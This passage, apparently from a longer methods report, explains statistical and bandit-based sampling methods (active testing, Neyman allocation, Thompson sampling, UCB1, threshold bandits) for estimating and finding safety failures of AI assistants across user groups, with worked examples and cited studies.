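The weights correct for unequal selection probabilities, the shrinking pool and each item's position in the sequence. They average 1, and each equals 1 when the probabilities are equal. In the example with 10,000 items, an item drawn first gets a weight of 0.36 if its selection probability was five times the uniform probability, and 8.2 if it was a tenth of the uniform probability.

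Weighting cannot correct for items that the evaluator could never have drawn. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the estimate is then too low, on average, by exactly those items' contribution. In the running example, leaving out stratum D would lower the average estimate from 1.04% to 0.74%. Kossen and colleagues therefore give every item at least a fifth of the uniform probability, which also limits the weights to about 5.

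### Active testing for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the model under test. Llama 2 7B and Gemma-3 4B both served as surrogates for Llama 2 70B. In one variant, the evaluator chose questions without first running the large model on them.

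The tests used four datasets, covering sentiment, subjectivity, financial news and hate speech, and the model had to choose one label for each sentence. Across these datasets, four versions of the target model and budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's squared error was 32% lower than random sampling's at the median.

Wrong labels caused the worst failure. After 400 labels, the squared error for one target on the sentiment data was more than three times as high with the 70B surrogate as with random sampling. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences with the highest loss and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. The problem disappeared after they removed these and other high-loss sentences. The same could happen in a safety evaluation, because one mistaken verdict from a judge model on an item with a low sampling probability would carry a large weight.

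Weak surrogates were also a problem. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the 7B surrogate answered only 42% correctly. Berrada and colleagues describe active testing with this surrogate as comparable to random sampling, but in their detailed results, its squared error for the strongest target was 17% to 40% higher than random sampling's, depending on the budget.

A team that runs active testing only once needs a way to estimate how accurate the result is. Berrada and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses and measures how much the estimate varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. The bootstrap treats the losses as independent, but each draw depends on the earlier ones, so there is no mathematical guarantee of how often the intervals contain the true value. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues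 derived confidence intervals for LURE that have such a guarantee, but only for large samples.

The tasks in these experiments had one-word answers, whereas people mostly use assistants for longer text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted active testing to models that write out their answers, and again divided the questions into strata. A small surrogate model answers every question ten times. The method groups each question's answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size.

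The number of labels for each stratum is then proportional to

N_h × (√(c_h × (1 − c_h)) + 0.75)

where c_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common answer. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation in Neyman's formula. The constant 0.75 ensures that even a stratum in which the surrogate always agrees with itself receives labels. Within each stratum the evaluator picks questions at random, so the stratified estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is.

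Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text questions (MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond) and one with images (MMBench), and simulated each evaluation 3,000 times. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, which corresponds to a 15% lower standard error. The method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On MMLU-Redux, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones.

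About half of the gain came from the strata alone. On MMLU-Redux, proportional allocation over the same strata reduced the squared error by an average of 8.6%, and the full method by 16.3%. Using the true standard deviations would have reduced it by 17.2%, so better variance predictions could have added little.

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also uses strata, but forms them from the model's internal activations and chooses among them with MC-UCB, the bandit algorithm from the previous section. Commercial services generally don't provide access to these activations. Within a stratum, AcTracer picks the item that best balances the sample instead of drawing at random, so there are no sampling probabilities with which to correct its estimates.

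### When the surrogate misses a group's failures

Liu and colleagues also tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, one based on individual words and the other on semantic entropy. Neither version beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to LURE's weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that the target model gets wrong, LURE rarely selects the question, but gives the error a very large weight when it does. A better measure of uncertainty didn't solve the problem, because the surrogate and the target still disagreed about which questions were hard.

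Random sampling also beat LURE in the image classification experiments of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared LURE with random sampling on nine benchmarks, labelling 1% of each. With each of two simple surrogates, LURE had the lower average error on only three benchmarks. They repeated each comparison just five times, so the result for any single benchmark is weak evidence.

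All these studies estimate how often a model gives the right answer or label, or how much probability it assigns to the right one. None measures the safety of an assistant's answers across user profiles. *ProEval* includes four datasets on harmful content, but the models act as safety raters, and a failure is a disagreement with human raters. A surrogate for user testing would have to predict from a profile and a question whether the assistant's answer will harm that user. It would probably do worst on groups that earlier tests left out.

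In the running example, suppose the surrogate was trained on conversations with users in strata A, B and C and predicts their failure rates correctly, but its training data included no failures from D. The evaluator draws 2,000 runs from a large pool, with probabilities proportional to the square root of each run's predicted failure rate. The table compares several predictions for D, whose true failure rate is 15%.

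| Sampling method | Expected runs in D | Weight of a run in D | Chance of finding no failure in D | Standard error of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.23 points |
| Surrogate predicts 15% for D | 201 | 0.2 | below 0.1% | 0.17 points |
| Surrogate predicts 0.2% for D, as for A | 26 | 1.6 | 2% | 0.22 points |
| Surrogate predicts almost 0% for D; minimum is a tenth of uniform | 4 | 10 | 55% | 0.42 points |
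| Surrogate predicts almost 0% for D; minimum is a hundredth of uniform | 0.4 | 100 | 94% | 1.23 points |

Treating D like the safest group loses most of the advantage over random sampling but does little other harm. The problem becomes serious when the surrogate predicts almost no chance of failure in D. With the minimum sampling probability that Berrada and colleagues used, a tenth of the uniform probability, more than half of all tests would find no failure in D, and their estimates would centre on 0.74%. A single failure in D would add half a percentage point to the estimate, and in a few tests two or more failures would push it well above the true rate. The estimates would still average 1.04% over many tests, but an evaluator who runs only one test could get an estimate far from that average.

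As with a pilot that finds no failures, the standard error calculated from such a test would be misleadingly small, at about 0.15 points. Bootstrapping would produce a similar standard error, because it only resamples results the evaluator already has.

Liu and colleagues' allocation would be safer. The constant 0.75 keeps every item's chance of selection at or above 60% of the uniform chance, so D would get at least 24 runs on average and the probability of finding no failure there would be at most about 3%. But that constant suits benchmarks on which models often fail. In the running example, it would keep the allocation close to proportional even if the formula used the true standard deviations, and the standard error would be 0.21 points, compared with 0.17 for Neyman allocation. An evaluator who already knows the user groups can instead use them as strata and set a minimum number of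 runs for each.

Another option is to use the predictions in the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues have a second model predict every item's loss, and replace each observed loss with

loss_i − λ × (predicted loss_i − average predicted loss)

before applying the LURE weights. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so with a fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased, and good predictions reduce its variance. In 1,000 simulated tests with up to 500 labels each, this method generally had a lower error than both LURE and random sampling. It would not help with D if the second model also predicted no failures there, because the correction would then leave the unexpected failures almost unchanged.

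*ProEval* relies more heavily on predictions. It learns from other models' past results which questions tend to fail together, then predicts the results for untested items. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, its estimate was often within one percentage point of the true error rate after one or two labels. But it does not reweight, so a false prediction that D is safe enters the estimate uncorrected. When Huang and colleagues used past results from models unlike the one under test, the estimate's error rose up to 100-fold.

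### Risk-weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a related method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's sampling probability depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A language model labels the sampled items, and Pinterest divides each result by the item's sampling probability when computing the estimate.

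The risk scores affect which items the language model labels, but not how it labels them. Poor scores should therefore widen the confidence interval without shifting the estimate. When the team replaces the scoring model, it samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within statistical error. A safety evaluator could make a similar check by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen runs.

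In three policy areas, the share of violations in the samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples based on views alone. The precision of the estimates improves by less than this because the weights vary. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Each area gets between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, or 5 to 50 times the whole budget in the running example.

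To monitor the weights, Dobi and colleagues report an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This measure can be misleading when the surrogate misses failures in a group. In the running example, with every run's sampling probability kept to at least a tenth of the uniform probability, the effective sample size would be about 1,380 out of 2,000, which looks acceptable. Yet the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 590 random runs, because the few runs with large weights are also the most likely to fail.

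Pinterest can also use a single sample to calculate rates for separate segments, such as viewers in one country, without new labels. An evaluator could do the same for age groups or other traits that were not used in the sampling. The precision for each segment depends on how many of its items are in the sample, so the rate for a small group may be very uncertain even when the overall rate is not.

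## Steering runs towards failures with bandit algorithms

Suppose the evaluator wants to find as many failures as possible rather than estimate P. Learning which stratum fails most often uses up runs in the other strata, so the evaluator has to balance exploration (testing strata whose failure rates are still uncertain) against exploitation (testing the stratum that looks worst so far). This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each arm is a stratum, and each failure earns a reward of 1.

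*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) measures a rule by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not always playing the best arm. In the running example, equal allocation has a regret of 194, because it finds 106 failures on average, while testing only D finds 300.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the method now called Thompson sampling in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. The evaluator represents uncertainty about each stratum's failure rate as a probability distribution. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after f failures and s passes the distribution is Beta(f + 1, s + 1), whose average is (f + 1) / (f + s + 2). As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, the algorithm draws one random rate from each stratum's distribution before each run. It then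 tests the stratum with the highest draw and adds the result to that stratum's counts.

The table shows a typical state of the running example after 20 runs in each stratum. The last column is for UCB1, an alternative algorithm described below.

| Stratum | Failures in 20 runs | Distribution | Average | Chance that Thompson sampling tests it next | UCB1 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | 4% | 0.66 |
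| B | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | 4% | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 15% | 0.71 |
| D | 3 | Beta(4, 18) | 18.2% | 77% | 0.81 |

Suppose the draws for A to D are 3%, 6%, 12% and 16%. The algorithm tests D because it has the highest draw. If the assistant passes, D's distribution becomes Beta(4, 19) and its average falls to 17.4%. Suppose the next draws are 2%, 1%, 19% and 14%. The algorithm now tests C, and if the assistant fails, C's distribution becomes Beta(3, 20), with an average of 13.0%.

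A greedy rule would test D every time until its average fell below C's. Thompson sampling also tests the other strata, each with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the worst. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as an advantage over rules that explore at random, which waste tests on strata that are almost certainly not the worst.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that for pass/fail rewards the method is as good as any consistent rule can be in the long run. An older theorem by Lai and Robbins sets the limit. With B runs in total, a stratum with failure rate p that is not the worst needs about

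ln B / (p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)))

runs, where q is the failure rate of the worst stratum. For 2,000 runs, the formula gives about 50 runs for A, 61 for B and 150 for C, and leaves 1,739 for D. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns very long tests. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, including one with rates of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, Thompson sampling had lower regret than other methods that share its long-run guarantee.

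### UCB1

UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced, involves no randomness. It tests every stratum once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

f / n + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of runs in the stratum so far and t is the number in all strata. Like MC-UCB, it adds an allowance for error to an estimate, but the estimate is the failure rate instead of the standard deviation.

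With the counts in the table, t is 80 and the allowance is 0.66 for every stratum, so UCB1 picks D. If the assistant passes, D's index falls from 0.81 to 0.79, which is still the highest. After five consecutive passes, D's index drops just below C's, and UCB1 tests C.

The allowance is more than four times the highest true failure rate, so UCB1 explores for a long time. Auer and colleagues proved an upper limit on UCB1's regret, but in the running example that limit is about 1,450 failures, and there are only 300 to find. Their variant UCB1-Tuned, which accounts for variance, did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a guarantee for it. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) uses a tighter bound that suits rare failures. A stratum with no failures in 20 runs has an index of 0.20 under KL-UCB and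 0.66 under UCB1.

### Severity weights and user features

Some failures do more harm than others. The judge in *Safe for Whom?* rated answers by a standard risk matrix, which multiplies the likelihood of harm by its severity. A bandit can use the same product. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) multiply each Thompson draw by a fixed impact score and test the option with the highest result. If a failure in C were five times as serious as one in D, the first set of draws above would give C a value of 5 × 12% = 0.60 and D a value of 1 × 16% = 0.16, so the algorithm would test C.

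Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested an airline's customer service agent, using scenarios as the arms. A scenario scores 5 if it involves an irreversible action. A booking change scores 4 if it needs payment or confirmation and 3 otherwise. A scenario in which the customer only wants information scores 1.

Their contextual version also borrows strength from features known before testing, such as whether the scenario involves a payment. After every trial, it refits a logistic regression (a simple model for predicting yes/no outcomes) to all the results so far. It then adds the predicted failure probability p̂ to each scenario's own counts, so that the distribution becomes

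Beta(1 + λp̂ + failures, 1 + λ(1 − p̂) + passes)

The weight λ was 2, so a prediction counted as much as two trials. For groups of users, the features could be age, health or length of history.

Such a prediction matters most when there are many groups and few runs. Suppose the model predicts a 12% failure rate for a group, and the group then passes all 20 of its runs. The mean estimate of its failure rate is 5.2% with the prediction and 4.5% without it. With four strata and 2,000 runs, predicting from features would hardly matter, but an evaluator with several hundred kinds of user could not give each one 20 runs.

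### The airline experiment

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury took 50 airline scenarios from τ-bench and added 20 of their own. In τ-bench, an agent uses software tools to serve simulated customers and must follow company rules. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. The researchers recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios.

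They then tested the allocation policies by replaying these trials. Each time a policy picked a scenario, it received that scenario's next recorded result. They repeated the replay 30 times with the trials in different orders, using the same orders for every policy. A policy's score was the total impact score of the failures it found. An oracle with access to every recorded outcome set the maximum score by picking the most serious failures.

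The six policies were:

- **Uniform** works through the scenarios in a fixed rotation.
- **Random** picks any scenario that has trials left.
- **Failure-rate** picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, except for a random choice 10% of the time.
- **Risk-aware** does the same but multiplies the failure rate by the impact score.
- **Thompson** multiplies a Thompson draw by the impact score.
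- **Contextual Thompson** adds the predictions from scenario features.

| Policy | Share of oracle's score, 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials | Trials spent on never-failing scenarios (budget of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% | 34.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% | 35.5% |
| Failure-rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% | 5.5% |
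| Risk-aware | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 5.5% |
| Thompson | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Contextual Thompson | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% | 2.8% |

At 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling scored 215.4 and uniform allocation 62.2, a ratio of about 3.5. The paper's cost figures imply that the contextual policy found about 44 failures with an average impact of 4.9, while uniform allocation found about 22 with an average impact of 2.9. So the contextual policy found about twice as many failures, and the rest of its gain came from choosing scenarios that the rule had already marked as serious.

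The simple risk-aware policy achieved most of this without Thompson sampling. Scenario features added about four percentage points at 50 trials and two at 100, and made no detectable difference after that. Thompson sampling clearly outperformed the risk-aware policy at 300 and 500 trials, probably because it explores less as evidence accumulates, while the simpler policy keeps making 10% of its choices at random.

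Replay allows a fair comparison between policies without running new trials, since all of them are tested on the same recorded outcomes. But the 30 repetitions only reshuffle the same 824 trials, so the significance tests don't measure how results would vary with another agent or another set of scenarios. Replay also partly explains why the gain shrinks, because any policy that has used 700 of the 824 trials must have found most of the recorded failures. In live testing, the evaluator can repeat a scenario as often as the budget allows, so a bandit's lead in the raw number of failures need not shrink.

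The high failure rate is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to user safety. About 43% of trials failed under uniform allocation, compared with 1% of runs for the average user in the running example. A bandit needs only a few trials to recognize a scenario that fails nearly every time, but far more to distinguish a stratum with a 1% failure rate from one with a 5% rate.

### Bandits for groups of people

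The closest precedent for steering tests across groups of people is Greece's COVID-19 border testing in the summer of 2020, when the country could test only about a sixth of arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the bandit system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Eva sorted travellers into types by country, region, age and gender, and revised the types weekly. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so Eva pooled information across types to make its estimates more stable.

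In the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. In October, when fewer travellers arrived and a larger share were tested, the ratio fell to 1.36. Bastani and colleagues had no randomly tested comparison group, so they estimated the results of random testing by reweighting Eva's own data. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many cases as policies based on each country's published case, death or positivity figures would have. Those figures were almost useless for predicting which countries' travellers were high-risk. A safety team that chooses user groups using general risk statistics could have the same problem.

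Eva had to choose each day's tests in advance, and laboratory results took up to two days. Evaluators who run many conversations in parallel also have to choose runs before earlier results arrive. UCB1 would assign a whole batch to one stratum unless it accounted for pending runs. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each run, which spreads the batch across strata. To account for pending tests, Eva updated its estimates as if those tests had returned the expected results.

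Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, ran a small field trial of Thompson sampling, using it to choose among library branches for pop-up virus testing in Columbus, Ohio. They gave each site imaginary starting results based on earlier testing and local knowledge, such as 6 positives in 60 tests. The algorithm chose only four locations before the study ended, so the trial shows that the method is practical but not that it finds more cases.

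### The cost to the population estimate

The more runs a bandit concentrates on the worst stratum, the less it reveals about the others. The table compares several ways of dividing 2,000 runs in the running example. The UCB1 row assumes that observed rates stay close to the true ones, and the long-run limit comes from Lai and Robbins's formula. The standard errors treat the numbers of runs as fixed in advance.

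| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Expected failures | Standard error of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 826 | 525 | 460 | 189 | 58 | 0.17 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 106 | 0.19 points |
| UCB1, approximately | 225 | 240 | 335 | 1,200 | 200 | 0.26 points |
| Bandit with at least 100 runs per stratum | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,600 | 251 | 0.39 points |
| Long-run limit for bandits | 50 | 61 | 150 | 1,739 | 269 | 0.53 points |
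| All runs in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 300 | no estimate |

The bandit that ends with 100, 100, 200 and 1,600 runs finds more than four times as many failures as Neyman allocation, but its estimate of P is only as precise as one from about 640 proportionally allocated runs. Stratum A contains 70% of users, so a single failure among its 100 runs would add 0.7 percentage points to the estimate of P, whose true value is 1.04%. Adaptive choice also distorts the observed failure rates, and the standard errors don't account for this distortion.

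There is an 82% chance that those 100 runs in A contain no failures. That result would only rule out rates above about 3%, which is 15 times the actual rate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials and no failures is only "unexamined", not "verified safe". They recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability. If the evaluator gave 1,000 runs to Neyman allocation and 1,000 to an efficient bandit, they would find about 150 failures and could estimate P from the Neyman half alone with a standard error of 0.24 points.

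Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured the same trade-off with US tax audits. Using audits from 2006 to 2014, they simulated selecting 600 tax returns a year. Random selection uncovered $12.7 million in unpaid tax, while always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment uncovered $43.6 million. But that second method's estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. A method that sampled at random, with higher probabilities for riskier returns, uncovered $40.5 million, and its estimates had an average error of 0.6%. Those estimates varied more between simulations than the ones from random selection, with a standard deviation of 24.5% compared with 14.7%.

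### When the bandit chases the wrong thing

An algorithm rewarded for each failure it finds can score well by finding the same fault repeatedly. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's objective gives full credit for every repeat. With up to 17 trials per scenario, the 44 failures found at the smallest budget could in principle have come from just three scenarios. They acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

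*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents Good-UCB, an algorithm that rewards only new discoveries and was designed to find dangerous faults in power grids. For each arm, it estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new fault by dividing the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of runs (the Good-Turing estimate). Suppose the 240 failures in D all come from six faults that have each appeared many times, while the 10 failures in C include seven faults seen once. The estimated chance of a new fault is 0 in D and 7 / 200 = 3.5% in C, so C looks more promising.

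Good-UCB also adds an allowance for error, and the constant in its guarantee would make that allowance about 0.89 for C after 200 runs. The evaluator would have to choose a smaller constant by judgement. Someone also has to decide when two failures have the same cause, which takes extra labelling and which people may disagree about.

**An unlucky start** can hide the worst stratum. D has a 20% chance of showing no failures in its first 10 runs. If C has already had one failure, a greedy rule will never go back to D, because C's observed failure rate will always stay above D's rate of zero. Garivier and Cappé point out that such early mistakes lead to low regret in most tests and very high regret in a few. A team that runs only one test therefore can't rely much on a good average in simulations.

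Thompson sampling recovers well from this start. After 10 passes, D's distribution is Beta(1, 11), and 57% of its draws exceed C's true rate of 5%. A wrong starting assumption is more dangerous. If the evaluator entered 198 imaginary passes for D because an earlier version of the assistant seemed safe, only about one draw in 27,000 would exceed 5%, so D would probably receive no runs. Rayo and colleagues also warn that wrong prior information can delay finding the best sites.

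Giving every stratum 50 real runs first would cut the chance of missing D's failures to 0.03%. With four strata this wastes little of the budget, because an efficient bandit would give each stratum about that many runs anyway, but with 40 strata it would use the whole budget.

More runs can't correct **a wrong severity score** that stays fixed throughout the test. C fails a third as often as D, so if C's score is more than three times D's, a severity-weighted bandit will send most of its runs to C. If the failures are equally serious, the evaluator will find far fewer of them than without weights. A score based only on the task would also miss the danger of ordinary diet advice for the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia in *Safe for Whom?*.

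The evaluator can score the severity of each failure after reading the conversation and update the stratum's average, but this takes labelling time, and the average improves slowly where failures are rare. It takes less effort to calculate the preferred stratum under several plausible sets of scores before testing. If different scores favour different strata, the evaluator can split the runs between them, but will then find fewer failures, weighted by the correct scores, than if every run had gone to the best stratum.

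Finally, **the assistant may change during testing**, for example when the developer installs an update. Suppose A has had 100 passes and no failures, and an update then raises its failure rate from 0.2% to 20%. Thompson sampling would almost always miss the change, because fewer than one in ten million draws from A's distribution would exceed D's 15%. UCB1 would probably catch the change if it came halfway through, since it sends about 80 of the last 1,000 runs to A. For this reason, Eva's designers reserved some tests for types with uncertain estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* explains that broad testing is needed to spot populations that used to be safe and are becoming risky.

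The cleanest remedy is to test one fixed version and start again after an update, which discards the earlier runs. The evaluator can instead discount old results, for instance by multiplying all earlier counts by 0.995 after each run. After another 500 runs, A's 100 passes would count as eight, and about a fifth of its draws would exceed 15%. The drawback is that the bandit keeps retesting safe strata and never has more than about 200 runs' worth of evidence.

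## Finding which user groups exceed a tolerated failure rate

In the previous section, the bandit that gave every stratum at least 100 runs found about 251 failures, but its results would not be enough to decide whether stratum C's failure rate exceeds a limit of 3%. With only 200 runs, C's observed rate would typically be 1.3 standard errors above that limit. An evaluator who has to approve the assistant group by group needs to know whether C is acceptable more than they need another hundred failures from D.

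The right allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. The goal of best-arm identification is to find the single best arm, which here is the user group with the highest failure rate. The goal of a threshold bandit is to sort all the groups into those with failure rates above a fixed limit and those below it. A global test only checks whether at least one group is above the limit.

### Naming the worst group

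Successive rejects, an algorithm that Audibert, Bubeck and Munos published in 2010, names the best arm within a fixed budget. It works in rounds. In each round it tests all the remaining strata equally often, and then drops the one with the lowest observed failure rate. With K strata, every stratum still in the test at the end of round k has had

n_k = (B − K) / (c × (K + 1 − k))

runs, rounded up, where c = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K. For four strata, c is 1.58. With 2,000 runs, the algorithm gives every stratum 316 runs and drops one, usually A. It brings the other three up to 421 runs and drops another, usually B. Finally it brings C and D up to 631 runs each and names the one with the higher rate.

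D would then be six standard errors above C, so the answer is almost certain to be right. The evaluator doesn't need that many runs, since 100 in each group would already put D 2.4 standard errors above C. But if D's true rate were 6% instead of 15%, the algorithm would wrongly name C about one time in five, even with 631 runs in each group. Both groups would still be well above a limit of 3%, and the evaluator would have spent most of the budget on deciding which of two unacceptable failure rates is slightly higher.

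Knowing which group is worst is also not enough to determine whether its failure rate is too high, because an assistant that fails every group less than 0.5% of the time still has a worst group.

### Sorting the groups by a limit

With a limit L, the difficulty of a stratum depends on how far its failure rate is from L and how much its outcomes vary. To put every stratum the same number of standard errors away from the limit, the evaluator needs

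n_h proportional to p_h(1 − p_h) / (p_h − L)²

For a limit of 3%, this sends about 77% of the runs to C, 16% to B, 6% to D and 2% to A. D, the worst stratum, needs few runs because it is 12 points above the limit. C and B are both two points from the limit, but C gets more runs because its outcomes have almost five times the variance.

| Stratum | True rate | Runs by the formula above | Runs under APT | Runs for a 90% chance of a clear verdict |
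|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 33 | 402 | 150 |
| B | 1% | 320 | 788 | 420 |
| C | 5% | 1,533 | 788 | 780 |
| D | 15% | 114 | 22 | 40 |
| All | 1.04% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,390 |

With 1,533 runs, C's observed rate would almost never be at or below the 3% limit. This would happen about 2% of the time under equal allocation and 9% of the time under proportional allocation.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which breaks down for A. Thirty-three runs cannot clear any group against a 3% limit, because a group that fails exactly 3% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 33 runs without a failure. It takes 99 clean runs to push that chance below 5%. The last column of the table corrects for this by also counting the variance that a stratum would have at the limit:

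n_h = ((1.64 × √(L(1 − L)) + 1.28 × √(p_h(1 − p_h))) / (p_h − L))²

The 1.64 keeps the risk of a wrong verdict at 5% for a group exactly at the limit, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of a correct verdict. C still needs more than half of the runs, but A and B need a larger share than the simple formula gives them. The four verdicts together take about 1,390 runs, so 2,000 would be enough if the evaluator knew the true rates in advance.

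APT, which Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier introduced in 2016, works without that knowledge. It tests every stratum once and then always picks the one with the lowest value of

√n_h × (|f_h / n_h − L| + ε)

The value is low if a stratum has had few runs or if its observed rate is close to the limit. In the Thompson sampling example, each stratum has had 20 runs, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 failures in A, B, C and D. With ε set to zero, the values are 0.13 for A and B, 0.09 for C and 0.54 for D, so APT tests C, which has the lowest value. Thompson sampling would most likely have tested D. If the run in C fails, its observed rate rises to 9.5% and its value to 0.30, so APT tests A or B next.

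Locatelli and colleagues proved that the chance of misplacing any arm shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. But APT does not account for differences in variance, so in the long run it treats B and C alike. The evaluator could divide each distance by the stratum's estimated standard deviation, which would bring the allocation closer to the 77% rule. A stratum with no observed failures would then have an infinite value, and the algorithm would never return to it unless the evaluator smoothed the estimate.

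The constant ε is a tolerance. Suppose C's true rate were 3.2%. It would take about 31,000 runs to place C's rate two standard errors above the 3% limit, and without a tolerance APT would allocate most of the budget to C. If ε is one percentage point, for example, a mistake about a group whose true rate is between 2% and 4% is acceptable. The evaluator should agree on that band with whoever set the limit.

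### Reducing uncertainty about the verdicts

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, take a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Their arms are the prompts of a benchmark, and they want to know how many prompts a model passes with a probability above some threshold. As in Thompson sampling, each prompt has a Beta distribution for its pass rate, which the algorithm updates after every answer. From this distribution it calculates g, the probability that the prompt's pass rate is above the threshold. The variance of the total count is the sum of g × (1 − g) over all prompts, so a prompt adds most to the variance when g is one half and nothing when g is 0 or 1.

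Before each new answer, the algorithm calculates how much one more answer from each prompt would reduce this variance on average, and picks the prompt with the largest reduction. The greedy version uses the average of each prompt's distribution for this calculation, while the other uses a random draw from it, as in Thompson sampling.

If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after 20 runs in each of the four strata, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 3% is 53% each for A and B, 87% for C and 99.7% for D. The greedy rule would test A or B next, because one more run there reduces the variance by about five times as much as in C. Given the same 80 results, a rule that collects failures would test D, and APT would test C.

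The 53% for A depends heavily on the starting assumption. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the probability that a group exceeds 3% is 97% before the first run, and it takes 98 clean runs to bring this below 5%. An evaluator who has results from an earlier version of the assistant could start from a more realistic distribution, but would have to defend that choice to anyone who doubts the verdict.

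Kher and colleagues compared the method with testing all prompts in rotation, using 1,000 simulated evaluations that drew on stored answers. The greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer answers on average on two agentic benchmarks: ALFWorld, where the model carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, and GAIA, where it searches the web to answer questions. On GAIA, the greedy version took about 8 answers per question to reach an accuracy that rotation reached after about 14.

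Those savings depend on what counts as the correct result. Kher and colleagues measured error against the estimate that the same Bayesian model gives after all 20 stored answers per prompt. By that measure, after 10 answers per prompt, rotation had three times the error of the greedy rule on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When they instead measured error against a count of the prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. That count is noisy with only 20 answers per prompt. Still, the experiment mainly shows that the greedy rule reaches the model's full-data estimate sooner, and it is weaker evidence that the greedy rule's estimate is closer to the truth.

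The result on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, is the most relevant to safety. Adaptive allocation saved nothing when the task was to find how many of the requests GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time, but it takes 59 refusals in a row to rule out a refusal rate of 95% or less with the usual 5% risk of error. The budget was 50 answers per request, so almost every request still needed more answers and there was little reason to prioritize one over another. At thresholds of 80% and below, the greedy rule saved 54% to 84%. Fourteen refusals in a row are enough to show that a request's refusal rate is above 80%, which frees the budget for the few requests that are still uncertain.

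Adaptive allocation should likewise help with user groups if some are easy to judge and others hard. But if all ten groups in an evaluation are safe and the tolerated failure rate is 1%, each group needs about 300 runs without a failure, whatever the allocation rule.

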